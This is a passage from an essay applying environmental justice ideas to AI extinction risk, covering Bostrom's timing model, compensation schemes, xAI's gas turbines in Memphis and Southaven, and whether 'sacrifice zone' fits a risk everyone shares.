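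Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them an average of 1,400 years left. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any chance of failure *x* below about 97%.

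This startling number depends on the 1,400 years and on the choice being now or never. If successful AI added only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If developers could wait while researchers made the technology safer, it might be foolish to accept a high risk today. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

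where *p* is the risk of an immediate launch, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ is the rate after a success. The table applies his models to three people. The risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
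|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 12.7 years | 13% |

All three would accept an enormous risk if the only alternative were never to launch the AI. If they could wait, the person with ten years left would launch at a risk of nearly one in two, while the person with sixty would wait until the risk fell to about one in eight. Both would face the same risk whatever launch date the developers chose, so any date suits one of them at the other's expense.

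Illness affects a person's interests as age does, because a sick young person may also have only ten years left. In Bostrom's account, poor people tend to die sooner, and those whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain from a world of abundance. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who could wait, but replies that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even after allowing for age.

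He concludes that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for speed. This is awkward for environmental justice, because that principle avoids the levelling-down problem but seems to favour launching an AI sooner even though it might kill everyone. One can resist his conclusion in several ways.

One objection is that the treatments might not reach the poor. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens and the people who carry out a successful launch might benefit disproportionately, but he leaves questions of distribution outside his paper. After a success, a 30-year-old farmer with 30 years left and only a 1% chance of getting the treatments would live another 43.7 years on average (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 30). On Bostrom's reasoning, the farmer should still accept a risk of up to 31%. His argument therefore holds up surprisingly well under unequal access, but only because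 even a tiny chance of 1,400 years adds so much to the average.

Many people would not value extra centuries that way. Bostrom discusses the view that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy, and that later years add little. If the same farmer counted only the years before seventy, success would be worth 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.1 years, and the highest acceptable risk would drop from 31% to 0.3%. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems unattractive mainly because of the illness and loneliness that come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people want to go on living, but it is much weaker evidence about how anyone should value a thousand years.

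Average life expectancy also doesn't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of people killed instead of the chance that everyone dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. The average would be the same whether the survivors were chosen by a fair lottery or because they owned shares in the company. Bostrom does not recommend such a launch, and says his models don't support any particular policy on their own. But anyone who quoted the 97% as an acceptable risk would be ignoring how the deaths and benefits are distributed, which is the concern of environmental justice.

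The most important objection is that Bostrom's model takes the farmer's poverty and short life expectancy as given, which is partly why haste looks attractive. Companies have often told poor communities to welcome a hazardous plant because they need the jobs, and campaigners answer that the communities should have had other jobs. Similarly, clean water, food and existing medicines could lengthen the lives of the poor without any risk of extinction. In the model, raising someone's remaining life from 10 years to 60 lengthens the wait that is best for them from four months to almost thirteen years.

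A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend this view as correct, all things considered, but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethics. People's actual preferences don't follow the model closely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes that he is 58 and worries about whether he will reach 65 or die in an AI apocalypse first. The model implies that someone his age would be fairly impatient for superintelligence, yet he finds the argument for acceleration abhorrent. Bostrom allows for such cases, since people may judge the risk differently or care about grandchildren and future generations.

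### When the owner breathes the same air

A factory owner who lives upwind of his chimney can save money on filters without breathing the smoke, and his neighbours can fairly accuse him of valuing their lives less than his own. The leaders of an AI company could not escape human extinction in this way. They would be subject to what Beck calls the boomerang effect, in which a risk harms the people who produce it. If they sincerely expect to survive, they presumably expect everyone else to survive too. This is a moral difference, and it gives developers a reason for caution that many polluters never had.

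Imposing a danger on others does not become acceptable just because you share it. A drunk driver risks his own life as well as his passengers', and nobody thinks this excuses him. He wants to avoid a crash, but he has accepted the risk for everyone based on what he wants from the journey.

Developers' self-interest protects bystanders only from gambles that are bad for the developers themselves. The shareholder in the first example would accept any risk below 20%, while the farmer should refuse anything above 1%. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks. Such people would lose only their remaining years, while humanity would also lose every later generation.

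Competition weakens the protection further. Suppose the risk is 25%, which is too high even for the shareholder. If all developers carry on, he can expect 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 years, less than the 40 he would have if they all stopped. But if only his own company stops, he loses his gains and the risk might fall only to 24%, which leaves him with 0.76 × 40 = 30.4 years. He therefore wants his company to continue. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern, because the company will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

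People who run a risk may also misjudge it. Those who think AI is very dangerous are less likely to found or join a company that builds it, so the people in charge probably rate the risk lower than most people who have thought about it. Developers' public documents show little sign that being exposed to the risk themselves has made them take it more seriously. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues reviewed documents from general-purpose AI developers and found that 15% of the developers acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems with unintended goals, while 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination. The sample covered only companies listed on a stock exchange in late 2025, so it left out Anthropic and several other leading developers.

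### Paying people for the danger

Courts usually make whoever caused a harm pay the victims afterwards. After an extinction there would be no victims, courts or company left. Even after a smaller disaster, the company might not be able to pay. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against. Any compensation for extinction risk therefore has to reach people while they are alive, like the extra wages miners get for dangerous work.

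With 40 years left and a 3% risk, the farmer in the first example breaks even if AI brings the equivalent of about 1.24 more years of life (40 × 0.03/0.97). That is three times what the farmer was going to get. For a rough price, suppose people would accept $30 for each 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which is low by the standards of rich countries. Compensation for a 3% risk would then be $9,000 per person, or $72 trillion for eight billion people. That is about 41 times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

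Current offers are much smaller. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that it will own. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund might explore large donations to non-profit organisations or direct payments to "specific populations". At the first day's closing price, 5% of the company comes to a one-time payment of about $11 for each person in the world. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, including earlier commitments. That would be about $44 per person.

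Nobody has yet settled who will choose the beneficiaries, and some plans exclude most of the world. Elon Musk, who also controls an AI developer, has promised a share in his company SpaceX to "every kid in America". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) gives an estimate of $11 billion for 72 million children, or about $150 each. A child in Malawi would get nothing despite facing the same chance of extinction.

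A windfall pledge is a promise to give away part of any profits above some very high level. It costs a company little today and could pay out vast sums if AI made the company extremely rich. Extinction would cancel the payment, but the break-even formula already accounts for this by counting gains only if people survive. The bigger difficulty is whether people trust the company to pay. If the farmer thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the money will arrive, the promised sum has to be ten times as large.

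A tax would depend less on goodwill. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on AI use measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. At a 10% rate, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. Companies that rent out computing power would check the token count, and the tax would go to the country where people used the AI, even if the computers were elsewhere. Countries in the Compute South could therefore collect revenue without owning any chips.

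Token taxes could bring some money to poor countries, but revenue would still follow spending, so most of it would go where people already benefit from AI. If half the people in a rich country spend $500 a year each on AI, a 10% tax raises $25 per head of population. If 1% of people in a poor country spend $100 a year each, the same tax raises 10 cents per head. Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, so the tax would mostly miss the businesses that provide most of Anthropic's revenue. As a percentage of the price, it would raise nothing from free chatbots.

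Sharing the gains also changes people's incentives. A charity or government funded by a developer's shares, or by taxes on AI use, loses income when development slows down for safety. But the shareholder becomes more careful. If he has to give up half of his ten-year gain, the highest risk worth taking falls from 20% to 11%. Redistribution could therefore make developers safer even if each bystander's portion remained far too small to compensate for the risk.

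Paying people whatever they would accept creates a further injustice, because the poorest would accept the least. A hungry farmer might accept $100 to face a danger that the shareholder would refuse to face for $100,000, though their lives are worth the same. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, whose work Sahebi and Formosa discuss, argues that people who gain from unjust global institutions have a duty to reform them. On that view, a gift from a company-owned fund is a poor substitute for rules that entitle the farmer to a share.

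The farmer might benefit just as much from greater safety. If developers spent part of their gains on lowering the risk from 3% to 2%, the farmer's life expectancy would rise by about 0.4 years, as much as the farmer was going to gain from AI in total. Everyone else would be safer too, and nobody would have to choose who benefits.

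## Which AI harms already fall unevenly, and do they bear on the shared risk?

Human extinction from AI would affect everyone but may never happen, while building AI already harms particular people. Environmental justice standards apply to these existing harms without adaptation. One of the best-documented cases is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI set up the supercomputers that train its chatbot, Grok.

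### Turbines beside Boxtown

Boxtown, a neighbourhood in southwest Memphis, began as a settlement of people freed from slavery after the Civil War. Most residents are Black, and the median income is $37,000. Industry moved into the area in the twentieth century. Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, mentions a military waste site nearby and a sterilisation plant that for decades released ethylene oxide, a gas linked to cancer.

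In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer, Colossus, in an empty factory about two and a half miles from Boxtown. The company had signed non-disclosure agreements with the city's utility and others, and one city council member learned of the project from the news. The utility could supply only 50 megawatts at first, a third of what xAI wanted, so the company brought in 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. It started running them before applying for air permits.

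In April 2025 the mayor said that only 15 of the turbines were in use, but campaigners' thermal images showed heat coming from 33. Hundreds of people attended a public hearing that month. In July the county health department permitted 15 turbines, on condition that they used selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust. The civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups appealed. ProPublica reports that their lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center say the original turbines violated the Clean Air Act, and that the health department disagrees.

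The neighbours did get some benefits. The city expected $13 million in tax from xAI in the first year and set aside $3 million of it for areas within five miles, according to NCRC's *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk’s xAI Economic Growth Claims*. The company also agreed to pay for renovations at four schools. But as in Warren County, officials held the hearing after the main decision had been made.

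The evidence that the first site made Boxtown's air much worse is weak. At the request of Chow's magazine, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. Average levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen 3%. Peak levels had risen 79% right beside the data centre and 9% in Boxtown. The researchers attributed the changes partly to a nearby power plant that had been running more.

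*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, by Namuun Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis, found an even smaller effect. They modelled how the turbines' pollution would spread and estimated that fine particles would increase by about 1%. Satellite data showed no significant change in these particles, and two days of monitoring in June 2025 roughly matched the model. However, the model relied on emissions reported by xAI, and two days of measurements could easily miss the worst peaks. 512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests* reports that city tests also found no dangerous pollution, although critics questioned how the city carried them out.

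Residents told Chow about gas smells and asthma attacks, but nobody can trace any attack to a particular turbine. A small increase in pollution may still matter in Boxtown, because fine particles there already exceeded the national limit. Officials applying the old American test were supposed to consider cumulative exposures for this reason.

### A larger fleet across the state line

The evidence is much stronger for xAI's second site. Colossus 2 is in Whitehaven, another part of Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi regulators accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and could run for up to a year without air permits. A year later, emails from regulators revealed 59 turbines, twice as many as the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). The number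 soon reached 69, and only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite readings from 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines rose by about half, after allowing for changes in the surrounding area. It was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines and extended downwind of them, which leaves little doubt that they were the source. Satellites measure gas in a whole column of air, so the readings don't show exactly what people breathed.

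About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase, two thirds of them in Tennessee. Of these residents, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 52% and 18% in the county that includes Memphis. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that was recently active is 25 kilometres away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, from fine particles that form when nitrogen oxides react in the air. These particles take hours to form and travel far, so the modelled deaths are spread thinly over many states, with about half more than 150 kilometres away and only 18% in Mississippi. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma and other direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, which is concentrated in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, so it omits much of the harm that would fall on people nearby.

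The amount of pollution is also uncertain. Qiang and colleagues multiplied each turbine model's known emission rates by its estimated running time. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimates emissions from the plume a satellite observed, using a method checked against seven power plants with known emissions. The NAACP's lawyers cite the amount the plant could emit, which is more than 5,000 US tons a year according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The table shows hourly rates converted to a full year.

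| Basis of the figure | Nitrogen oxides, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Limit for the permanent plant that will replace the turbines | about 400 |
| Turbine models and running times | 1,900 |
| NAACP's lawyers, potential emissions | more than 4,500 |
| Satellite observations of the plume | 7,600 |

The campaigners' figure falls between the two independent estimates, which differ by a factor of four. Records of gas deliveries to the site support the lower estimate. If the higher estimate, from satellite data, is right and deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the turbines would cause about 18 deaths a year instead of 4.4. Both studies are preprints, and both find emissions far above the permanent plant's limit.

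### The lawsuits

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 for running a power plant without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. In June the Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened national security. A Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

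Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October and wrote that she did not consider these concerns relevant (Truthout, *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* adds that she had not yet decided whether to grant a preliminary injunction. On 30 November the federal government asked her to let it appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). Residents of southern Memphis had already filed a separate class action over noise and lost use of their property, which their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), announced in September.

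The company says it will replace the temporary turbines with the permitted plant, which could take at least a year. Mississippi's current order allows the turbines with SCR to stay until December 2026, while most of the dirtier ones without it can stay until some time between March and July 2027.

None of this litigation depends on the race or income of the people downwind, because the Clean Air Act applies in the same way whoever they are. Campaigners call such a place a sacrifice zone, but after President Trump revoked the 1994 order, the NAACP's best legal argument was that the company lacked a permit.

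### Water, minerals and data work

Data centres also use water for cooling. In 2022 *The Oregonian* reported that Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, had used 355 million gallons the year before, more than a quarter of the city's total. The city had gone to court to keep such figures secret. Most of those computers were probably doing ordinary internet work, so not all of this water use was due to AI. Data centres can also relieve pressure on local water supplies. In Memphis, xAI began building an $80 million plant to clean waste water for cooling. A steel company and a public power producer agreed to use the treated water too, which would reduce how much they take from the city's aquifer.

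AI servers and the power lines that supply them need copper and other metals. *Energy transition minerals and their intersection with land-connected peoples* (Owen, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) mapped 5,097 mining projects and found 54% of them on or near Indigenous peoples' land. Most of these minerals go into power grids, vehicles and batteries, so AI adds to a burden that would exist without it.

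Low-paid data work is more directly connected to AI. Billy Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, found that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, a rate that Sama said also covered its other costs. The labels helped OpenAI build a filter that protected millions of users from such material, but the work harmed some of the labellers.

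### Are these separate questions?

One view is that these harms have nothing to do with extinction, because they have different causes and remedies. Fitting SCR to every turbine that lacks it would prevent about 88% of the deaths that Qiang and colleagues estimate, and running xAI's computers on solar power would give Boxtown cleaner air, but neither would make Grok safer or change any risk of losing control over AI. Keeping the questions apart also helps the campaigners, because residents' complaints about the exhaust are equally valid whether or not they believe AI could cause extinction.

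Haste is a cause of both problems, however. xAI used portable turbines because the grid could not supply enough power on the company's schedule. Gaffney cites an estimate that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so even a short delay is expensive. The same competitive pressure can also lead companies to cut safety testing short. A court that stopped the turbines might slow the training of one advanced model, but that would reduce the shared risk only if rivals did not take xAI's place.

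Governments can undervalue precautions against both local and global risks when they count only harm within their borders. Over 30 years, selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on a new turbine prevents damage worth about 1.5 times its cost. If Mississippi counted only harm to its own residents, the benefit would fall to less than a third of the cost. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If its government counted only its own citizens' deaths in a global catastrophe, it would leave out about 96% of the victims and spend too little on precautions.

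### Adding local and global burdens together

A second view is that pollution, badly paid work and extinction risk all come from one enterprise, so people should count them together. A Boxtown resident breathes exhaust from turbines that power AI and also faces the risk that AI will kill everyone, while the head of an AI company faces only the risk of extinction. This view fits the environmental justice movement's concern with cumulative exposure.

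The arithmetic helps the argument less than one might expect. The table adds a 3% extinction risk to everyone's cancer risk in the earlier example of the imaginary incinerator, with risks given out of 10,000.

| | Town | Rest of county | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local risk only | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Local and global risk | 304 | 301 | 3 | 1.01 |

The difference stays at about 3 in 10,000 (strictly 2.91, because the same person can't die from both causes). But the ratio drops from 4 to almost 1, so an official who compared total risks by their ratio would conclude that the town had almost no grounds for complaint. By that measure, a company could make its local pollution look fairer by endangering the whole world. To avoid this absurd result, officials should use the difference or assess the local burden separately.

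Adding the global risk does leave the worst-off people worse off, and a rule that gives them priority counts their loss more heavily. But the extra weight is small. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of surviving some period and another has a 99% chance, and both lose three percentage points. If the planner adds up the square roots of survival chances, the first person's loss counts only about 5% more than the second's. In the incinerator county, where the chances are nearly equal, the worst-off people's loss would get almost no extra weight.

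The view is more convincing as a claim about what a company owes to particular people. If xAI exposes the people near its turbines to both exhaust and a global risk, they have two complaints against it. Money for schools may partly make up for the exhaust, but it does not settle what the company owes them for the global risk. Some burdens also can't be added together, since there is no common unit for a Kenyan worker's distress and a chance of extinction.

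Even when both harms are measured in deaths, the totals are very different. A 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, while the Southaven turbines cause about four a year on the main estimate. Anyone who tackled problems in order of expected deaths would never address the harm in Memphis.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Several critics fear that concern about existential risk is already drawing attention away from other harms. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, warn against treating existential risk in isolation and argue that a focus on it sidelines other ethical concerns. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers made a similar objection to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They thought the letter focused on powerful future minds and left out present harms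 such as the exploitation of workers. On this view, attention is limited, so people who worry about a global catastrophe have less left for harms to the people around them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how much various AI risks concerned them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In general, participants were much more concerned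 about present harms than about existential risk.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also say they were concerned about both dangers without having to choose between them. A foundation with $10 million can't spend the same money on air monitors in Memphis and on research into loss of control, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. To learn whether talk of extinction affects those decisions, researchers would have to study grants, budgets and laws, and separate its influence from everything else that changed at the same time.

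Memphis offers little support for the idea that fear of extinction crowds out concern for local people. The federal government invoked national security and American leadership in AI against the NAACP, and local supporters of the project emphasised tax revenue and investment. Promises about AI may have done more than warnings about it to overshadow Boxtown's complaints. But according to Chow, Musk invested billions in AI partly because he feared what would happen if the wrong people developed it first. If that is right, concern about a catastrophe helped start the company that brought the turbines. A survey of the public could not detect such an effect.

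Cleaning up the exhaust doesn't have to compete with work on catastrophic risk either. Qiang and colleagues estimate that SCR costs about $14,000 per tonne of nitrogen oxides removed for new turbines used over 30 years. At that price, removing 90% of their estimated emissions would cost about $24 million a year. A data centre that uses a gigawatt could bring in at least $10 billion a year, about 400 times as much, according to an estimate Gaffney cites. Retrofitting turbines that will be used only briefly costs much more per tonne, which is a good reason to require SCR before they arrive.

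## Do "disproportionate burden" and "sacrifice zone" apply when everyone is exposed?

The terms "disproportionate burden" and "sacrifice zone" both seem to require a comparison with people who are better off. Boxtown's residents can be compared with people in other parts of the country who breathe cleaner air, but extinction would leave nobody better off.

A burden can be disproportionate only in comparison with something. A bystander could compare her position with that of other groups alive now, the people who profit from AI, or the people who decide how to build it. She could also compare it with the position she would be in if nobody had built the AI, or with that of people living at other times.

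### Five comparisons

The bystander cannot complain that she is more likely than other people alive now to die in an extinction, because everyone has the same chance. If some people could survive, the burden would be disproportionate, but the event would not be an extinction. The burden of extinction is still disproportionate in years of life, because some people would lose more than others. A 3% risk takes an average of 2.1 years from a child who would otherwise live another 70 years, and 0.3 years from a pensioner with ten years left. Differences between age groups often even out over a lifetime, since a young worker who pays for other people's pensions expects to get one later. This difference would not even out, because today's children would die before they grew old.

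To compare the farmer with people who profit, we need an idea of burden that covers more than risk, because he and the shareholder in the earlier example both face a 3% risk. The shareholder gains the equivalent of ten years of life if all goes well, so he runs 0.3 percentage points of risk for each year gained. The farmer gains 0.4 years, so he runs 7.5 points per year gained, 25 times as much. His risk is literally disproportionate to his gain. Giving him more of the gains would correct this, but so would reducing the shareholder's gains to the farmer's level. The ratio also becomes infinite for anyone who gains nothing, however small the risk, so it is useful only alongside the size of the risk.

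One way to judge whether a burden is disproportionate is to ask whether one group imposes much more risk on another than it receives in return. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but bystanders impose almost none of the danger from AI on the people who decide how to build it. The head of an AI company could fairly complain that his rivals impose nearly all of his own risk on him, since in the earlier example of a 25% risk, the danger would fall only to 24% if his company alone stopped. But developers as a group impose the whole 25% on bystanders.

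The fourth comparison is with the same people in a world where nobody built the AI. Suppose the chance of extinction this century would be 0.1% without advanced AI and is 3.1% with it. Each person's risk is then 31 times as high as it would have been, even though everyone else's rose too. This turns a comparative standard into an absolute one, because it measures how much danger developers add to each person's life. Incinerator smoke that spreads evenly over a county passes a comparison between residents but fails this one. American environmental impact statements already include a comparison of this kind, since agencies have to consider what would happen if they took no action. An analyst still has to set a limit on the increase, such as 1 in 10,000 a year.

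The answer depends heavily on what the analyst compares the present situation with. A company may claim that others would have built the same AI without it, so it added only one percentage point to the 25% risk. If five companies each claimed this, they would together accept responsibility for 5 points and nobody would be responsible for the other 20, even though the whole risk would disappear if all five stopped. It therefore makes more sense to compare the present situation with one in which they all stop. Bostrom also compares people's lives with and without superintelligence, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he counts the diseases it might cure among the harms of not building it. One could also compare a hasty launch with a later, safer one. In Bostrom's example, the risk is 50% today and 19% after a wait of 9.4 years, so launching today adds 31 points.

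The last possible comparison is with people at other times. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 3% in every century, the chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Our ancestors almost certainly faced a much smaller risk, so people alive now bear a disproportionate burden compared with them. One weakness of this inference is that nobody would be here to make it if humanity had died out. People alive now may also bear a larger burden than their descendants. If AI succeeds, later generations will inherit the cures and wealth it produces without having run the risk. If it kills everyone, there will be no later generations, and it is disputed whether people who never exist can bear a burden.

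### From cattle pens to Cancer Alley

In the early 1970s, ranchers and public land managers in western American states such as Colorado and Wyoming commonly fenced off "sacrifice areas". They let livestock ruin the ground around pens and feeding places to spare the rest of the pasture, especially in very wet or dry periods. Juskus's *Sacrifice Zone* explains how the phrase moved from ranching to energy. After the oil embargo of 1973, the United States wanted more of its fuel to come from the West. A committee of the US National Research Council studied whether land could recover from strip mining, in which miners remove the soil and rock above a seam of coal. In its 1974 report, the committee called places that would never recover "National Sacrifice Areas (Abandon the Spoils)".

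The committee did not explain the phrase, and people in the coal states were furious. Ranchers, environmentalists and Indigenous groups began using it as an accusation. One journalist told Congress in 1974 that such areas would be sacrifices to greed and "the god of conspicuous consumption".

Other accounts give the term a nuclear origin. San Antonio Current credits it to American officials dealing with the remains of uranium mining and weapons production in the 1980s, but the 1974 report predates them. *From rationalized exploitation to supra sacrifice zones* (Ipsen and McMillan Lequieu, 2024) also begins with a report on mining. It says activists and residents then applied the term to nuclear waste near Native American reservations and to polluted neighbourhoods beside factories. More recently, writers have extended it to exploited workers and climate change.

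The environmental journalist Steve Lerner did much to establish the current meaning of "sacrifice zone" with his 2010 book *Sacrifice Zones*, about American "fenceline communities" that live with contamination from factories and military bases. Juskus generalises Lerner's definition to places where poor and marginalised residents are exposed to disproportionately high levels of toxic substances and other hazards. The best-known example is Cancer Alley, an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana with the country's largest concentration of petrochemical and fossil fuel plants.

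David Boyd, a Special Rapporteur (an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council), brought the term "sacrifice zone" to the United Nations. *The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* (Boyd, 2022) describes sacrifice zones on several continents. In Kabwe, Zambia, lead mining and smelting have left 95% of children with raised blood lead levels. In the Niger Delta, after decades of oil pollution, people live to 40 on average, compared with 55 in Nigeria as a whole. In one Louisiana parish, the concentration of chloroprene, which causes cancer, was 8,000 times the level that American regulators consider acceptable.

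Boyd accepted that all humans are exposed to pollution and toxic chemicals, but he still found the burden disproportionate because poor and marginalised people bear much more of it. As he uses the term, it can therefore apply even when everyone is exposed, as long as some people can be exposed more than others.

Five conditions recur in these accounts, though few writers list them all:

- The harm has a boundary. Ranchers put a fence around it, and Lerner's communities live beside one.
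- The damage lasts. The 1974 committee had in mind land that nobody would restore.
- Others treat the residents as expendable. Boyd's word is "disposable".
- The benefits go elsewhere. Boyd mentions higher profits for shareholders and cheaper energy and goods for consumers. In *Pipeline Logic and Culpability*, an article about Louisiana, an energy sacrifice zone is a place where residents suffer for the sake of economic gains in other places.
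- Other people make the decision. The residents of Boyd's zones have no part in it.

### Does humanity meet these conditions?

Juskus argues that sacrifice zones exist only in relation to "green zones" or "abundance zones", which stay pleasant because the harm goes somewhere else. Similarly, a rancher's fence is useful because it protects the rest of the pasture. Extinction would leave no protected zone, because nobody lives outside the Earth.

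In *Respatializing Toxic Harm*, the geographers Thomas, Joseph and Crow‐Miller (2026) object that the idea of a sacrifice zone assumes that pollution stays inside a boundary, when even ordinary pollution escapes. The turbines in Southaven are evidence for this, since about half of the modelled deaths are more than 150 kilometres away. The objection doesn't apply if a sacrifice zone only requires that people inside it suffer much more than people outside. Kabwe easily meets that condition, but humanity as a whole can't, because there is nobody outside it to compare with.

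Extinction would be lasting damage, but it hasn't happened. Children in Kabwe already have lead in their blood, whereas a person exposed to extinction risk may live to 90 without any injury from it. The term "sacrifice zone" therefore fits badly at every stage, because the damage would be done only once no residents were left. A town below a cracked dam is a closer comparison than a polluted one. Its residents have a serious complaint even if the dam holds, and they would probably describe the problem as negligence.

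Whether AI developers treat people as expendable depends on what the word means. The committee that wrote about strip mining expected the damage and proposed to accept it. Developers do not plan to kill anyone and would die in the same event, so contempt for a particular population can't explain what they do. But risking people's lives for benefits they will mostly not share is also a way of treating them as expendable. A developer who believes there is a 10% chance of killing everyone and carries on is arguably doing that, even if he risks his own life too. A developer who sincerely believes the risk is negligible may be careless, but he is not sacrificing anyone.

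The condition about benefits is partly met. The largest gains from AI go to a small number of owners and employees, and many people get little. But these owners are exposed to the same catastrophic risk as everyone else, whereas a mining company's shareholders can avoid the pollution in Kabwe by living elsewhere. Many bystanders also benefit from free chatbots and may benefit from new medicines.

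Only the condition about decisions applies to nearly everyone without much argument, because a few companies and governments control how developers build the most capable AI systems.

### Bikini and New Mexico

From 1946 to 1958, American forces exploded more than 60 nuclear weapons at or near Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands. Boyd writes that the islanders still suffer from high rates of cancer, birth defects and psychological trauma. Thyroid and other cancers particularly affect women and girls. The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, without telling the poor communities living there.

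These places meet all five conditions. The atolls and the test range had boundaries, the harm has lasted for generations, and distant governments made the decisions for their own military advantage. In 1946 the American military governor of the Marshall Islands, Ben Wyatt, asked the people of Bikini to leave their atoll, saying this was for the good of mankind.

Even an islander who believed Wyatt could ask why her people in particular had to lose their home for everyone's peace. Developers of AI also promise a good for all humanity, but they offer a gamble that everyone shares, not a trade in which a small group loses and everyone else gains. If the gamble succeeds, nobody has died for anyone else's benefit, and if it fails, everyone dies and the only benefits are those people gained beforehand. A bystander's complaint is therefore that nobody should have to run the risk, not that one group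 has to bear a loss for the rest.

The tests and human extinction also call for different remedies. The United States could have moved the tests, left the islanders at home or compensated them properly. It could at least move the islanders away from the explosions, although many lost their land for good. Nobody can move humanity out of reach of extinction, so the only protection is to make extinction less likely.

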